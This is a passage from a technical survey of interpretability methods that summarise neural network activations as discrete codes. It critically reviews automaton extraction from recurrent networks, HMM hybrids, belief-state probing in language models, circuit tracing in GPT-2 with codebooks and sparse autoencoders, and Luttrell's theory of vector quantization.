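2. Feed the network each possible symbol and note which cell the new activation falls in.
3. Treat every newly reached cell as a new state, and repeat step 2 from the first activation that reached it.
4. When no new cells turn up, merge states that no later input can tell apart.

In the worked example, a network with two state neurons learned to reject strings that contain three 0s in a row. Dividing each neuron's activation range into three intervals gave nine cells, and the procedure visited six of them. The task needs only four states: the string so far ends in no 0s, one 0 or two 0s, or it has already been rejected.

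For a larger test, Omlin and Giles generated a random ten-state automaton and trained networks with eight state neurons to imitate it. They extracted automata with q from 2 to 10 and chose the smallest one that classified all the training strings correctly. Its average error was often much lower than the network's:

| Training strings | Length of test strings | Network | Smallest automaton |
|---|---|---|---|
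| 1,000 | up to 15 | 0.84% | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 4.59% | 0.02% |
| 300 | up to 15 | 9.74% | 3.21% |
| 300 | 1,000 | 25.89% | 12.39% |
| 100 | up to 15 | 38.09% | 38.19% |

Omlin and Giles explain that the network's internal states become less stable as strings get longer. An automaton remains stable because every transition ends exactly in one of its states. It therefore solves the task better than the network does, but describes the network less faithfully, since a faithful description would reproduce the network's errors.

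The grid is also impractical for large networks. Even with two intervals per neuron, 50 neurons give 2⁵⁰ cells, or about 10¹⁵. Clustering the activations with k-means avoids this, but the researcher has to choose the number of clusters in advance. *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) instead starts with a single region and divides it only when the network's behaviour requires it.

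Weiss and colleagues use L*, an algorithm that learns an automaton from the answers to two kinds of question: whether the network accepts a particular string, and whether a proposed automaton matches the network on all strings. Running the network once answers the first. No one can check infinitely many strings to answer the second, so their method compares the proposed automaton with another, built from the current regions the way Omlin and Giles built theirs. When the two automata differ on a string, the method runs the network on it. If the proposed automaton was wrong, L* gets the string as a counterexample. Otherwise the regions were too coarse, and the method splits one of them in two.

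Every state in the resulting automaton is therefore based on actual inputs to the network. Agreement between the two automata still doesn't prove that either matches the network. In tests on seven standard small languages, the method recovered the correct automaton for each in under a second. It also found errors in networks that had seemed perfect. One network trained to recognise balanced brackets classified more than 44,000 training strings correctly, but the method found an unbalanced string that the network accepted. When the method finds many such errors, the automaton can grow so large that extraction becomes very slow.

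Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, extended the idea to networks that choose actions, such as moves in a video game. They looked for a Moore machine, an automaton in which each state has an output, here an action. They trained two small autoencoders, one on the network's memory vectors and one on its features of the current observation. The autoencoders round each unit in their narrowest layer to −1, 0 or 1, so eight units allow 3⁸ = 6,561 codes. Koul and colleagues then inserted the autoencoders into the network, recorded which memory code followed each pair of memory and observation codes, and merged equivalent states and observations.

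They first tried this on artificial tasks with known memory requirements. In most settings the network still performed perfectly right after the insertion. Fine-tuning it to match the original network's action probabilities restored perfect performance in all but one of the remaining settings, which reached 98%. This reduces the worry, raised in the section on fine-tuning, that the codes might describe a different network.

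The method also worked on six Atari games. A perfect policy for Pong needed only three memory states and ten observations. The networks made no meaningful use of memory in some games, and in others they ignored observations in any meaningful sense and effectively played a fixed routine. These differences would be hard to see by watching the games. Koul and colleagues couldn't train high-performing networks with discrete memory from scratch on Atari, so they had to train a continuous network first.

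*Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* (2024) applies the query-based approach to transformers. All these methods work best when a finite-state machine can describe the behaviour. Ordinary text is less predictable, which is one reason to use an HMM.

### Combining HMMs with recurrent networks

In *Increasing the Interpretability of Recurrent Neural Networks Using Hidden Markov Models*, Krakovna and Doshi-Velez (2016) tested whether an HMM could summarise an LSTM, a recurrent network with gates that control what it remembers. They trained models to predict the next character in Shakespeare (1 million characters), the Linux kernel source code (5 million) and the Penn Treebank (5 million).

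The first approach fits an HMM with 20 hidden states to the recorded activations of a trained LSTM. Each state produces activations from a normal distribution with its own mean and covariance. K-means sets the initial states, and the fitting then alternates between sampling the sequence of states and updating the probabilities.

The HMM fitted to LSTM activations predicted text poorly. On Shakespeare, its average log-likelihood was −2.74 (closer to zero is better), while an HMM with 20 states fitted directly to the text scored −2.50. These scores correspond to choosing among about 15 and 12 equally likely characters. On the Penn Treebank, the scores were −2.58 and −2.28. The LSTM's activations evidently contain useful information that the 20 states lose. Krakovna and Doshi-Velez chose 20 states because 20 directions captured almost all the variation in the activations, but 20 directions can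 hold far more than 20 distinct states, about a million if each direction is either high or low.

Their other two approaches combine the models instead of using one to explain the other. In the sequential hybrid, they first fit an HMM to the text, then give its state probabilities to the final layer of an LSTM as extra inputs. The LSTM only has to learn what the HMM misses, so it can be smaller and perhaps easier to read. In the joint hybrid, they train both parts together, which takes about ten times as long. A later version of the paper by Krakovna and Doshi-Velez gives these scores:

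| Text and LSTM size | LSTM alone | Sequential, 10 HMM states | Sequential, 20 HMM states | Joint, 10 HMM states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linux, 5 | −2.54 | −2.33 | −2.25 | −2.37 |
| Linux, 10 | −2.17 | −2.14 | −2.07 | −2.19 |
| Linux, 15 | −2.03 | −1.96 | −1.96 | −2.00 |
| Linux, 20 | −1.88 | −1.87 | −1.85 | −1.91 |
| Shakespeare, 5 | −2.41 | −2.30 | −2.26 | −2.21 |
| Shakespeare, 10 | −2.23 | −2.19 | −2.16 | −2.12 |
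| Shakespeare, 15 | −2.10 | −2.13 | −2.07 | −2.03 |
| Shakespeare, 20 | −2.03 | −2.05 | −2.02 | −1.97 |

The HMM helps most when the LSTM is very small. With 15 or 20 LSTM units on Shakespeare, the sequential hybrid with 10 HMM states is slightly worse than the LSTM alone. The comparison also favours the hybrids because they have more parameters than an LSTM with the same number of units. On Shakespeare, the sequential hybrid with 5 LSTM units and 20 HMM states has 2,165 parameters and scores −2.26, while a plain LSTM with 10 units has 2,130 parameters and scores −2.23.

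The hybrids' main advantage is therefore readability. On the Linux code, one HMM state covered comments and indentation, another covered other spaces, and a third covered punctuation and brackets. Clusters of the LSTM's activations divided the text differently, for example separating opening from closing brackets. These features are fairly superficial, and Krakovna and Doshi-Velez judged them from coloured text and did not test whether they affect the predictions.

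The later version also used medical recordings to predict heartbeats from six signals. On one patient's data, a hybrid with 5 LSTM units scored −0.33, the same as the best LSTM. When the models were tested on new patients, the HMM, the LSTM and the hybrid all scored −0.54 on continuous signals, so combining the HMM and LSTM did not improve the score.

### Neural HMMs over speech codes

Speech is a natural place to model transitions, because a speech sound usually lasts for several frames of audio. A method that chooses each frame's code separately can switch back and forth within one sound. Yeh and Tang tried to prevent this by learning the codes and their transitions together, in a neural HMM. It multiplies two probabilities at each frame:

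p(zₜ | zₜ₋₁, earlier audio) × p(xₜ | zₜ)

The model uses two probabilities. The first is the probability of the current code given the previous code and the audio up to five frames earlier, which a recurrent network processes. The second is the probability of the current audio given the code. Training adds up the probabilities of all possible code sequences and adjusts the model to make the actual audio more likely.

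For comparison, Yeh and Tang removed the link from the previous code but kept the number of parameters the same. They measured normalized mutual information with speech sounds, and also treated every change of code as a predicted boundary between sounds. The boundary score, F1, combines precision and recall:

| Codes | Mutual information, no link | Mutual information, neural HMM | Boundary F1, no link | Boundary F1, neural HMM |
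|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12.9% | 18.6% | 51.9% | 66.1% |
| 50 | 13.4% | 32.5% | 38.7% | 46.6% |
| 100 | 26.4% | 34.6% | 42.4% | 45.1% |

Linking the codes improved both measures at every codebook size. When there were five codes, they roughly matched vowels, closures, fricatives (such as "s"), nasals and silence. More codes captured finer differences but produced too many boundaries.

The link benefited the network's continuous activations less. When a classifier used them to identify speech sounds, the link lowered its error rate from 20.3% to 19.7% with 100 codes, but raised it from 20.7% to 21.0% with 50. These results also depend on linking each code to the one seven frames earlier, instead of the one just before. Seven frames is 70 milliseconds, close to the average length of a speech sound, and shorter gaps worked less well.

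A neural HMM is harder to interpret than an ordinary one because its transition probabilities depend on the earlier audio, so no single table can show how likely one code is to follow another. The codes become more meaningful, but the model also uses information outside them to predict the next code.

### Why the best predictor needs a continuous state

This limitation applies even when a process has only a few hidden states. Someone who sees only the outputs can't be sure of the current state, so the best predictor has to track the probability of each one. Researchers call this set of probabilities the belief state. After each new output, the predictor updates the belief state by applying the transition probabilities, multiplying each state's probability by the probability of the output in that state, and rescaling so that the total is 1.

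In the novel example, the probability of narration is 0.99 after `a a`, 0.79 after `a a b`, 0.45 after a second `b`, and 0.17 after a third. The probability that the next code is `a` falls from 0.66 after the first `b` to 0.47 after the second and 0.32 after the third, although the current code is `b` each time. The process has only two hidden states, but the belief, here the probability of narration, can take a very large number of values between 0 and 1. With three hidden states, beliefs are points in a triangle, and the points that occur can form intricate patterns.

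Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, looked for these patterns in six language models with no special training for the task. They gave the models sequences of 20,000 letters generated by 40 different HMMs. The models' predictions improved quickly over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off. The researchers then trained linear probes to read the correct belief state from the residual stream late in each sequence. At the best layer, the probes explained between 83% and 99% of the variance in the belief states on held-out positions.

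Such scores can be misleading, because many things are easy to read from a vector with thousands of numbers. Probes trained on shuffled or random beliefs failed, which rules out the simplest version of this problem. But for most HMM families, the probes also scored surprisingly well when each letter was independent of the others or depended only on the previous one. They usually scored higher on the full sequences, so the activations seem to contain information about longer histories, but the raw scores overstate how much.

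Balcells and colleagues also tested whether the models use this information. At the last ten positions, they edited the part of the activations that represents the belief so that it represented the belief from a different history. In roughly the last third of the layers, this shifted the models' predictions towards those that fit the new belief, while inserting a random belief did not. But a belief state also determines the next-letter probabilities, so the edit might work only through those. Edits that left these probabilities unchanged could still be read from later layers, but whether they affect later predictions is unresolved.

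Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) are more sceptical in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*. They compared 12 language models with standard prediction methods on 75 HMMs, then examined the activations of Qwen-3-1.7B. They could easily read the correct belief from early layers, but when the HMM's outputs were noisy and its hidden state changed slowly, replacing the entire activation in those layers didn't steer the model's output. In OLMo-2-1B, the belief was also readable, but replacing activations had no effect on the predictions at any layer tested.

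The representation with the strongest effect on Qwen's predictions came from a simpler method, which predicts the next output from a weighted combination of the last few outputs. Dai and colleagues conclude that language models approximate the best prediction from a limited window of recent outputs, rather than updating a belief over the whole history.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. In their four main examples, Balcells and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-9B predicted about as well as a method that uses only the last 4 to 11 letters. A limited window can give nearly the right belief because old evidence fades. In the novel example, if no new codes arrive, the gap between the belief and 50% shrinks by a tenth at each step, so about 12% of it remains after 20 steps. Under either account, the model's predictions depend on a graded summary of recent outputs, which a single code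 can record only approximately.

### Recurrent networks that imitate HMMs

A network that generates the outputs of an HMM does not necessarily have one cluster of activations per hidden state. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models*, Torre, Viscione and colleagues (2025) trained recurrent networks to turn random noise into sequences with the same statistics as an HMM's outputs. Without noise, a trained network settled at a single resting point, not at one point per hidden state. With noise, its activations moved around a closed loop, slowly in some regions and quickly between them.

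In the network that imitated a two-state HMM, noise gradually built up in a slow region until it activated a group of three "kick neurons", which pushed the network towards the other region. Each direction had its own group. Silencing these neurons trapped the network where it was, so they cause the switches.

A codebook would probably find the slow regions, but it would miss how close the network is to switching. The network typically stays more than eight steps in the core of a slow region, but only two to eight more once it reaches the edge where the kick begins, and a single code for the region would hide this difference. The number of clusters also isn't a reliable count of the hidden states. When Torre and colleagues increased the number of hidden states from two to five in HMMs whose states form a line, the networks didn't develop any more slow regions. They produced the finer differences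 by changing how the output layer maps positions on the loop to outputs. For HMMs with other structures, the networks did combine several loops.

### When one code per step is enough

One code per step is a fair summary when the latest output almost reveals the hidden state. Dai and colleagues found that in this case a predictor using only the latest output is nearly optimal, and that changing the information about that output in Qwen steered its predictions almost as well as changing the full belief. If narration and dialogue in the novel produced their usual codes 99% of the time instead of 80%, the first b would lower the probability of narration from over 0.99 to 0.16, and the second to about 0.002. The belief would then be close to 0 or 1 most of the time, and two codes could represent it well.

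A few codes can be enough when fixed rules govern the process, as in the languages that Omlin and Giles used. A few codes can also be enough to answer a coarse question, such as where one speech sound ends and the next begins, even if they would predict the audio badly.

More codes can approximate a graded belief, but the number needed grows quickly with the number of states. Ten codes can cover a belief over two states in steps of 0.1. A belief over four states has three independent probabilities, so the same precision can take hundreds of codes. Neighbouring codes then represent degrees of confidence instead of separate concepts.

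A researcher can measure how much information the codes lose by training one model to predict the next output from the current code and another to predict it from the full activation. If the two do about equally well on held-out data, the code keeps most of the information that helps predict the next output. If the first model does worse but catches up when it is also given the previous few codes, the sequence of codes still holds the missing information, and an HMM or a longer history can recover some of it. If the first model still does worse, the codebook has probably discarded information the network could use.

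## Tracing codes from layer to layer

A codebook for one layer describes what a network has computed by that point, but not how the network computed it. Training a separate codebook for every layer is a poor solution, because neighbouring layers of a transformer contain much of the same information. Suppose a token's residual stream is (3, 1) after one layer, and the next layer adds (0.2, −0.1). The new vector is (3.2, 0.9), which is almost identical, but the two layers' codebooks would still need separate entries for these vectors, with unrelated index numbers.

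Sparse autoencoders have the same problem. *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models* (2025) points out that training one for each layer takes a lot of compute and often produces redundant features. One project trained 256 of them for Llama-3.1-8B alone, and it can be hard to tell which one is relevant to a given input. But the layers do differ, as the clusters from different layers of BERT showed, so a useful method has to separate the information a layer passes on from the information it adds.

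### Turning a prompt into a string of codes

The 2024 forum post *Can quantised autoencoders find and interpret circuits in language models?* describes an early attempt to read codes across all 12 layers of the language model GPT-2 small. It uses a task called indirect object identification, where a typical prompt is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct next word is "Mary", the name that has appeared only once. GPT-2 small got 79.7% of such prompts right in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026).

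The task is a good test because researchers already know much of the mechanism. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced the behaviour to 26 attention heads in seven groups by intervening on the model's internal components. Two of these groups are the S-inhibition heads, which suppress the repeated name, and the name-mover heads, which produce the remaining one. Researchers use the term "circuit" for a set of components that carries out a task.

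The post's experiment recorded the residual stream at the last token of 500 such prompts and 500 random passages from the internet. This gave 13 vectors per text, one for the embedding (the token's initial vector) and one for each layer. A vector-quantized autoencoder then assigned each vector a code from one shared codebook, so each text became a string of 13 codes.

The author trained a decision tree to find the codes that distinguish the task. A decision tree is a classifier that applies a series of yes-or-no tests, each chosen to separate the two groups as well as possible. Its depth is the largest number of tests it applies to one text.

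| Task prompts compared with | What the tree asks about | Depth | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random text | Code numbers as quantities | 17 | 93.5% |
| Random text | Code numbers as quantities | 2 | 93% |
| Random text | Presence of particular codes | 6 | 100% |
| Similar prompts with a third name | Presence of particular codes | 5 | 89% |

The first two trees split on whether a code number was above some threshold, which makes little sense because the numbers are arbitrary indices. The third split on whether a particular code was present. It applied at most six tests to each text, although a tree of that depth can contain up to 63 different tests.

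The perfect score showed little about the task. The author rebuilt the residual stream from the most informative codes, filled the other layers with random codes, and converted the last layer's vector into next-token predictions. The top ten tokens were all names, so the last layer's code seemed to mean only that a name comes next, which is rarely true at the end of a random passage.

The next experiment used harder counterexamples. They had the same form as the task prompts, but a third person, such as Charlie, gave the drink, so a name still had to come next. Each code now described what one component added to the residual stream instead of the running total. In the numerical example above, this means encoding (0.2, −0.1) instead of (3.2, 0.9). Each text had 26 codes, including one for every attention layer and one for every MLP block.

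With a codebook of only 32 entries, a tree of depth 5 was right 89% of the time. A simple search for a repeated name would be right every time, so the accuracy matters less than where the informative codes are. The most informative code was in attention layer 8 (counting from 0), which contains S-inhibition heads.

To test this layer's role, the author ran GPT-2 on eight prompts with the names swapped, replaced the output of one attention layer at a time with its output on the original prompts, and measured how far this restored the preference for the correct name. Layer 8 had the largest effect. This supports the choice of layer but not the meaning assigned to the code, because the test replaced the layer's entire output.

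### Working backwards to a circuit

To find a whole circuit, "Interpreting the Hidden Activations of Neural Networks with Discrete Codes" applies decision trees backward through the network. The first tree identifies the code that best distinguishes the task. The next tree uses the codes of earlier components to predict whether that code is present. The code that best predicts it becomes the new target, and the search continues until it reaches the start of the network.

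The result was a chain of six components, none of them an MLP block. According to the author, all six correspond to layers with heads in the known circuit, including the S-inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8. The author put the probability of such a match by chance at 0.0208%, assuming that the search picks six of 24 components at random and that eight of the 24 contain circuit heads. There are 28 ways to choose six from those eight and 134,596 ways to choose six from all 24, and 28/134,596 is about 0.0208%. The author acknowledges that this is an extreme simplification.

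Both assumptions make the match look more impressive than it is. The texts differ in a name before the last token, and only attention can carry that difference to the last token, so the search may favour attention layers. If the search picked only from the 12 attention layers, the chance of six matches would be 3%. The count of eight is also too low. The 26 heads that Wang and colleagues identified sit in 11 of the 12 attention layers, all except layer 1, so six attention layers chosen at random would all match half the time. One match is also doubtful, because the author labels the component for layer 0 "embed", and an embedding has no attention heads.

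In the comments, one reader asked how a naive baseline or a sparse autoencoder would score, and wanted a test on a different kind of text because the training and test prompts were so alike. The author agreed that the method's hits and false alarms need measuring, but rejected the charge of overfitting because the codebook was trained without labels. The decision trees did use labels, so the search as a whole was partly supervised.

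In the post's one comparison, the same backward search on the raw residual stream produced a different chain that fitted the known circuit less well. This favours the codes, but the raw search could only pick single coordinates, and there is no reason to expect these to be meaningful in the residual stream. With either codes or raw activations, the search can only return a chain, while the real circuit has several heads working in parallel.

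### Codes for individual attention heads

Single heads allow a stricter comparison with the known circuit than whole layers do. In *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models*, O'Neill and Bui (2024) computed codes separately for each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads. For each prompt, they averaged a head's output over all tokens, passed the average through a sparse autoencoder with 200 features, and used the index of the strongest feature as the head's code. A head's score is the number of codes that occur in the task prompts but never in the counterexamples. For example, a head with codes 3, 7 and 9 in the task prompts and 7 and 12 in the counterexamples scores 2.

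Training the autoencoder took only ten prompts, and the whole search took under three seconds. ACDC, an established method that removes connections and checks how the output changes, takes hours. On three tasks, the code counts generally ranked the circuit's heads above the others more reliably than ACDC and two older methods did. The exception was one version of the test on a program documentation task, where ACDC did better.

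O'Neill and Bui then checked whether the heads they had found could do the indirect-object task. They kept these heads' normal outputs and replaced those of all other heads with outputs from prompts with the subject's name swapped. A logit difference of 3.55 means that the model considers the correct name e^3.55, or about 35, times as likely as the wrong one:

| Heads with normal outputs | Number | Logit difference |
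|---|---|---|
| All | 144 | 3.55 |
| Known circuit | 26 | 4.11 |
| Heads found from codes | 40 | 3.62 |
| Random other heads | 40 | −2.23 |
| None | 0 | −3.55 |

The codes clearly locate heads that matter, but this circuit is about 50% larger than the known one and performs worse. On a task where the model must complete a year so that it is later than another, the codes selected 29 heads, while the known circuit has nine. O'Neill and Bui also chose the cut-off score that agreed best with the known circuit, which is impossible for a task whose circuit is unknown. They suggest that one cut-off might suit any task because the best values for two tasks were similar, but the best value for the third was many orders of magnitude higher.

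A simpler method ranks heads by how much their average output differs between task prompts and counterexamples. With ten prompts, it was less accurate than using the codes. With about 500, it reached an AUROC of 0.80–0.85 on two tasks but got worse on the third. The ten-prompt comparison favors the codes on the task about years, because training the autoencoder took only ten prompts but counting codes reliably took all 500.

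The choice of counterexamples matters here too. On the task about years, unrelated sentences gave considerably worse results than sentences of the same form. This fits the forum experiment, where random text mainly produced a code for names. O'Neill and Bui also acknowledge that their codes may be hard to interpret. The method can be used to find heads involved in a task, but it doesn't show what their codes mean.

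### One codebook between two layers

*Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* (Garg, Yu and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) uses one codebook to connect two layers. The method, CLVQ-VAE, takes a token's activation at a lower layer, transforms it slightly, and samples one of the five nearest codes from a codebook of 400. A decoder then estimates the activation at a higher layer. Because each token gets only one code, the method doesn't show the steps between the two layers.

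The researchers used layers 8 and 12 of BERT and RoBERTa, layers 28 and 32 of Llama-2-7B, and layers 32 and 36 of Qwen2.5-3B. They used the same three tasks as Yu and colleagues did for VQLC: movie reviews, toxic comments and news topics. For each text, the researchers found the token that most influenced the model's prediction and looked up its code. They then took a vector representing the whole text at the lower layer and removed the part along the code's direction. A probe trained on unedited vectors then predicted the class from the edited one.

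The table gives the probe's accuracy in percent. "Other code" means removing a code assigned to other tokens instead, and "codes only" is a version of the method discussed below.

| Model and task | Unedited | Code removed | Other code removed | Code removed, codes only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, reviews | 87.8 | 5.9 | 62.0 | 5.6 |
| RoBERTa, toxicity | 91.2 | 61.3 | 88.9 | 51.5 |
| RoBERTa, news | 72.8 | 9.9 | 28.6 | 10.7 |
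| BERT, reviews | 82.5 | 53.1 | 77.6 | 75.6 |
| BERT, toxicity | 90.0 | 73.7 | 86.1 | 87.5 |
| BERT, news | 74.6 | 64.9 | 73.7 | 74.4 |
| Qwen, reviews | 87.3 | 61.1 | 70.6 | 72.5 |
| Qwen, toxicity | 83.1 | 58.1 | 65.2 | 59.3 |
| Qwen, news | 88.8 | 75.4 | 71.4 | 80.3 |
| Llama, reviews | 90.5 | 78.5 | – | – |
| Llama, toxicity | 84.3 | 79.3 | – | – |
| Llama, news | 89.0 | 87.6 | – | – |

The largest effect was for RoBERTa on movie reviews, where the probe's accuracy fell by 93.2% of its original value, to 5.9%. The smallest was a 1.6% fall, for Llama on news topics. The movie reviews have only two classes, so if the edit had erased the sentiment, the probe would be right about half of the time. Since it is almost always wrong, one can still read the sentiment from the edited vector by reversing the probe's answers. The edit evidently moves the vector to the wrong side of the probe's boundary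 instead of deleting the information.

Removing the influential token's code did more damage than removing another code in eight of the nine settings with this control. The control is somewhat lenient, since Garg and colleagues favoured codes far from the one they were testing. Even so, removing another code cut RoBERTa's accuracy on news topics from 72.8% to 28.6%, so part of the effect there isn't specific to the chosen code. The codebook's vectors in this setting are very similar, with an average cosine similarity of 0.91, so removing any of them removes much of what they share.

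The most direct test of whether crossing layers helps is to compare CLVQ-VAE with a codebook that rebuilds layer 8 from itself. In the paper's first version, this single-layer codebook came close to CLVQ-VAE's best result, which was for RoBERTa on movie reviews. It reduced the probe's accuracy to 9.5%, compared with 7.8% for CLVQ-VAE, and both figures had a standard deviation of about 4.5 points. CLVQ-VAE led by 7 to 24 points in that version's other three settings. In the revised version, CLVQ-VAE had the largest effect in five of the 12 settings, clustering in three, the single-layer codebook in two, and two kinds of sparse autoencoder in one each. Crossing layers seems to help in some settings, but the 93.2% drop is not good evidence for it.

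Information can bypass the codebook because the decoder also receives the encoder's outputs. The researchers removed this path in a "codes only" version. Removing a code then had a larger effect in two of nine settings, both with RoBERTa, and a smaller effect in the other seven. For BERT on news topics, the effect fell from 9.7 points to 0.2. The codebook's vectors also became more alike in eight of the nine settings.

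Garg and colleagues conclude that the extra path helps the codebook learn distinct, relevant concepts. The results fit this conclusion, but the extra path also means that the codes are only part of what connects the two layers. Their comparison covers the removal test and the similarity of the codes. It does not measure how accurately the codes alone predict the higher layer, which would show how much of the connection the codes explain.

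The removal test can't show whether the language model uses the codes, because the probe is a separate classifier and the model never processes the edited vector. For Llama and Qwen, that vector is an average over all tokens, which these models don't compute when they make a prediction. A stronger test would put the edited activations back into the lower layer, run the remaining layers and measure the model's own answer.

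The probe also limits comparisons between layers. Garg and colleagues report that layers 0 to 4 of BERT and RoBERTa contain few relevant concepts, since removing codes there made no difference. But the probe was already at chance on these layers before any edit, so it had no above-chance accuracy to lose. Layers 8 to 12 also don't always show the largest effect. For RoBERTa on toxic comments, accuracy fell more when a code was removed between layers 4 and 8, dropping from 76.9% to 17.3%.

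### How readable are the cross-layer codes?

The codes often depend on the context as well as the word. In RoBERTa, "entertainment" got one code in a negative review and another in a positive one. Of the tokens given the first code, 91% came from negative reviews, and of those given the second, 97% came from positive reviews. Between 28% and 76% of the content words tested changed their most common code with the class of the text. This suggests that some codes stand for the class itself. RoBERTa had been trained on these tasks, so its word vectors at layer 8 may already reflect its prediction for the whole text.

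Four language models rated how well each method's codes explained a prediction, on a scale of 1 (poor), 2 (fair) and 3 (good). The averages were 1.89 for CLVQ-VAE, 1.82 for the single-layer codebook, 1.80 for a cross-layer sparse autoencoder and 1.68 for clustering. CLVQ-VAE won two thirds of the pairwise comparisons between methods, but the differences in average rating are small and every average is below "fair". The four models' ratings agreed only moderately, and hardly at all on news topics. The researchers also initialised the codebooks differently for the ratings, so the rated codes are not the same as those in the removal table.

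CLVQ-VAE's advantage is clearer in the human ratings. Fourteen people saw word clouds for 19 movie reviews, but not the reviews themselves, and guessed whether the model had classified each review as positive or negative. They guessed correctly 78% of the time with CLVQ-VAE's codes and 54% with clusters, where chance is 50%. Their average confidence was 8.4 out of 10 for the codes and 6.0 for the clusters. The model had misclassified about half of the reviews, so people could not have scored well just by guessing the true sentiment.

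The annotators also agreed much more about the codes than about the clusters. Since they were still wrong 22% of the time, nearly all of them probably misread the same four or so of the 19 word clouds. The study covers one task and compares CLVQ-VAE only with clustering, so it can't show whether a single-layer codebook would have been just as readable.

### Matching features between layers

Another option is to keep a separate set of features for each layer and work out which ones correspond. *Mechanistic Permutability* (2024) does this for trained sparse autoencoders by comparing their weights, without running any text through the model. Matching all the features accurately became harder when they were less sparse, with more than about 100 active at once.

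Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026), in *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, build the correspondence into the training. Their method describes each layer's activation with 32 active features and learns to predict the next layer's features from them:

1. Encode the activation at one layer as 32 features with real-valued strengths.
2. Decode these features into an estimate of the next layer's activation.
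3. Encode the estimate with the next layer's encoder and keep the 32 largest values.
4. Compare the result with the features of the next layer's actual activation, and adjust the first layer's encoder and decoder to reduce the difference.

Training starts at the last layer, whose features must reproduce the model's output, and works back towards the input. Every layer's features therefore have a target that relates to that output through the later layers.

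The researchers tested the method on eight language models with up to about 2 billion parameters. They measured how strongly each feature connects to the features of the next layer, and what share of the total strength comes from the five strongest connections. In GPT-2 Large, the share was 55% for their method, 37% for crosscoders (sparse autoencoders that span several layers) and 23% for ordinary sparse autoencoders. Forcing all layers to share one encoder gave only 21%. Methods that use one codebook for every layer, as the forum experiment did, may have the same problem, because giving features in different layers the same index number doesn't make them correspond.

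Kaneko and colleagues note that these scores partly measure what the training optimised. Better evidence comes from steering towards positive sentiment or truthful answers. When the methods were compared at edits that changed the model's output by equal amounts, theirs had the largest effect in 15 of 16 combinations of model and task. Removing their method's strongest features also changed the output more, on average, than removing those of the best competing method. Kaneko and colleagues have not yet run human studies or traced the complete causal path of any feature.

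Examples from GPT-2 Large show why following a feature from layer to layer can be difficult. One feature, for positive judgements such as "excellent performance", kept a clear successor from layer 14 to layer 17. A feature for speech split into one for what someone said and one for who said it. Several features for attribution merged, and a feature for local syntax gradually lost its successor. A string with one code per layer can represent the first feature's path, but it cannot directly record a split or a merger.

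## Treating the layers as a Markov chain

In a simple feed-forward network, each layer computes its activation only from the layer below. If the inputs are random, the activations form a Markov chain over layers instead of time. In the 1990s Stephen Luttrell, of Britain's Defence Evaluation and Research Agency, used this view to derive vector quantization from the single aim of describing the state of every layer in as few bits as possible. The theory explains why an encoder should pick the nearest code, and it penalizes each extra code. But it was made for training networks, and codes assigned to an existing network may not form a Markov chain.

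### Folded Markov chains

Luttrell (1994), in *A Bayesian Analysis of Self-Organizing Maps*, began with a chain that goes up and then back down. An encoder turns an input x into a code y, possibly at random, with probabilities Pr(y | x). A decoder then draws a reconstruction x′ from the inputs that could have produced y. Bayes' theorem gives the probability of each:

Pr(x | y) = Pr(y | x) Pr(x) / Pr(y)

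Luttrell calls this a folded Markov chain. The aim is to minimise D, the average squared distance between x and x′.

Suppose a code stands for the inputs 0.9 and 1.1, which are equally likely. Then x and x′ are two independent draws from this pair. They are equal half the time and differ by 0.2 the other half, so their average squared distance is 0.02. This is twice the average squared distance to the pair's mean, which is 0.01. The same doubling holds for any group of inputs, so

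D = 2 × the average of ‖x − m(y)‖²

where m(y) is the mean of the inputs with code y.

*Stochastic Vector Quantisers* (Luttrell, 2010, written in 1999) describes the encoder that minimises D. If an encoder divides its probability among several codes, its error is a weighted average of their squared distances, and an average can't be lower than its smallest value. The best encoder therefore always picks the nearest code, and the best vector for each code is the mean of its inputs. These are the two steps of k-means, and Luttrell didn't have to assume them because they follow from the aim of accurate reconstruction.

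### Counting the bits for every layer

Luttrell (1997) extended the idea to many layers in *A Unified Theory of Density Models and Auto-Encoders* by replacing the squared distance with the length of a description. *Modelling the Probability Density of Markov Sources*, which Luttrell submitted to a journal in 1998 and posted online in 2006, gives a shorter version.

If outcome i has true probability Pᵢ, a binary code designed for probabilities Qᵢ uses an average of −Σᵢ Pᵢ log₂ Qᵢ bits per outcome. This average is lowest when Q equals P, where it equals the entropy. For example, encoding a fair coin takes 1 bit per toss under the correct model, but an average of 1.74 bits under a model that gives heads a 90% chance.

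Luttrell applies this to the joint state of all the layers. P describes what happens on the way up: data arrive at the input, and each layer determines the next, possibly with some randomness. Q is a model that runs downwards. It gives a probability to each state of the top layer, and then to each state of every lower layer given the layer above it. The average cost is

L(P, Q) = average of [−log Q(top) − log Q(layer below | top) − … − log Q(input | layer 1)]

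The description starts with the state of the top layer and continues down to the input, using each layer to shorten the description of the one below. Training adjusts the encoders in P and the decoders in Q to reduce the total description length.

This total is never lower than the description length of the input alone, so minimising it may seem wasteful if the only goal is a good model of the data. Luttrell replies that there is no special reason to favour the input when modelling accurately, and that a joint objective treats every layer equally.

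The choice also affects what kind of code the network learns. The Helmholtz machine, an earlier network with upward and downward passes, has a similar objective but subtracts the entropy of the internal states given the input. This term rewards an encoder for spreading its probability over many codes. Luttrell's objective lacks this term, so it favours encoders that always give the same input the same code.

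### Quantization error plus the cost of a name

With two layers, the input is a vector x of d numbers and the top layer is a single code y. Luttrell's model assumes that the inputs with code y are scattered around m(y) in a bell curve with standard deviation s:

Q(x | y) = V / (√(2π) s)^d × exp(−‖x − m(y)‖² / 2s²)

V is the size of a tiny cell of input space. The formula needs it because an exact description of a real number would take infinitely many bits. Taking the negative logarithm turns the exponential into a squared distance, so the total cost is

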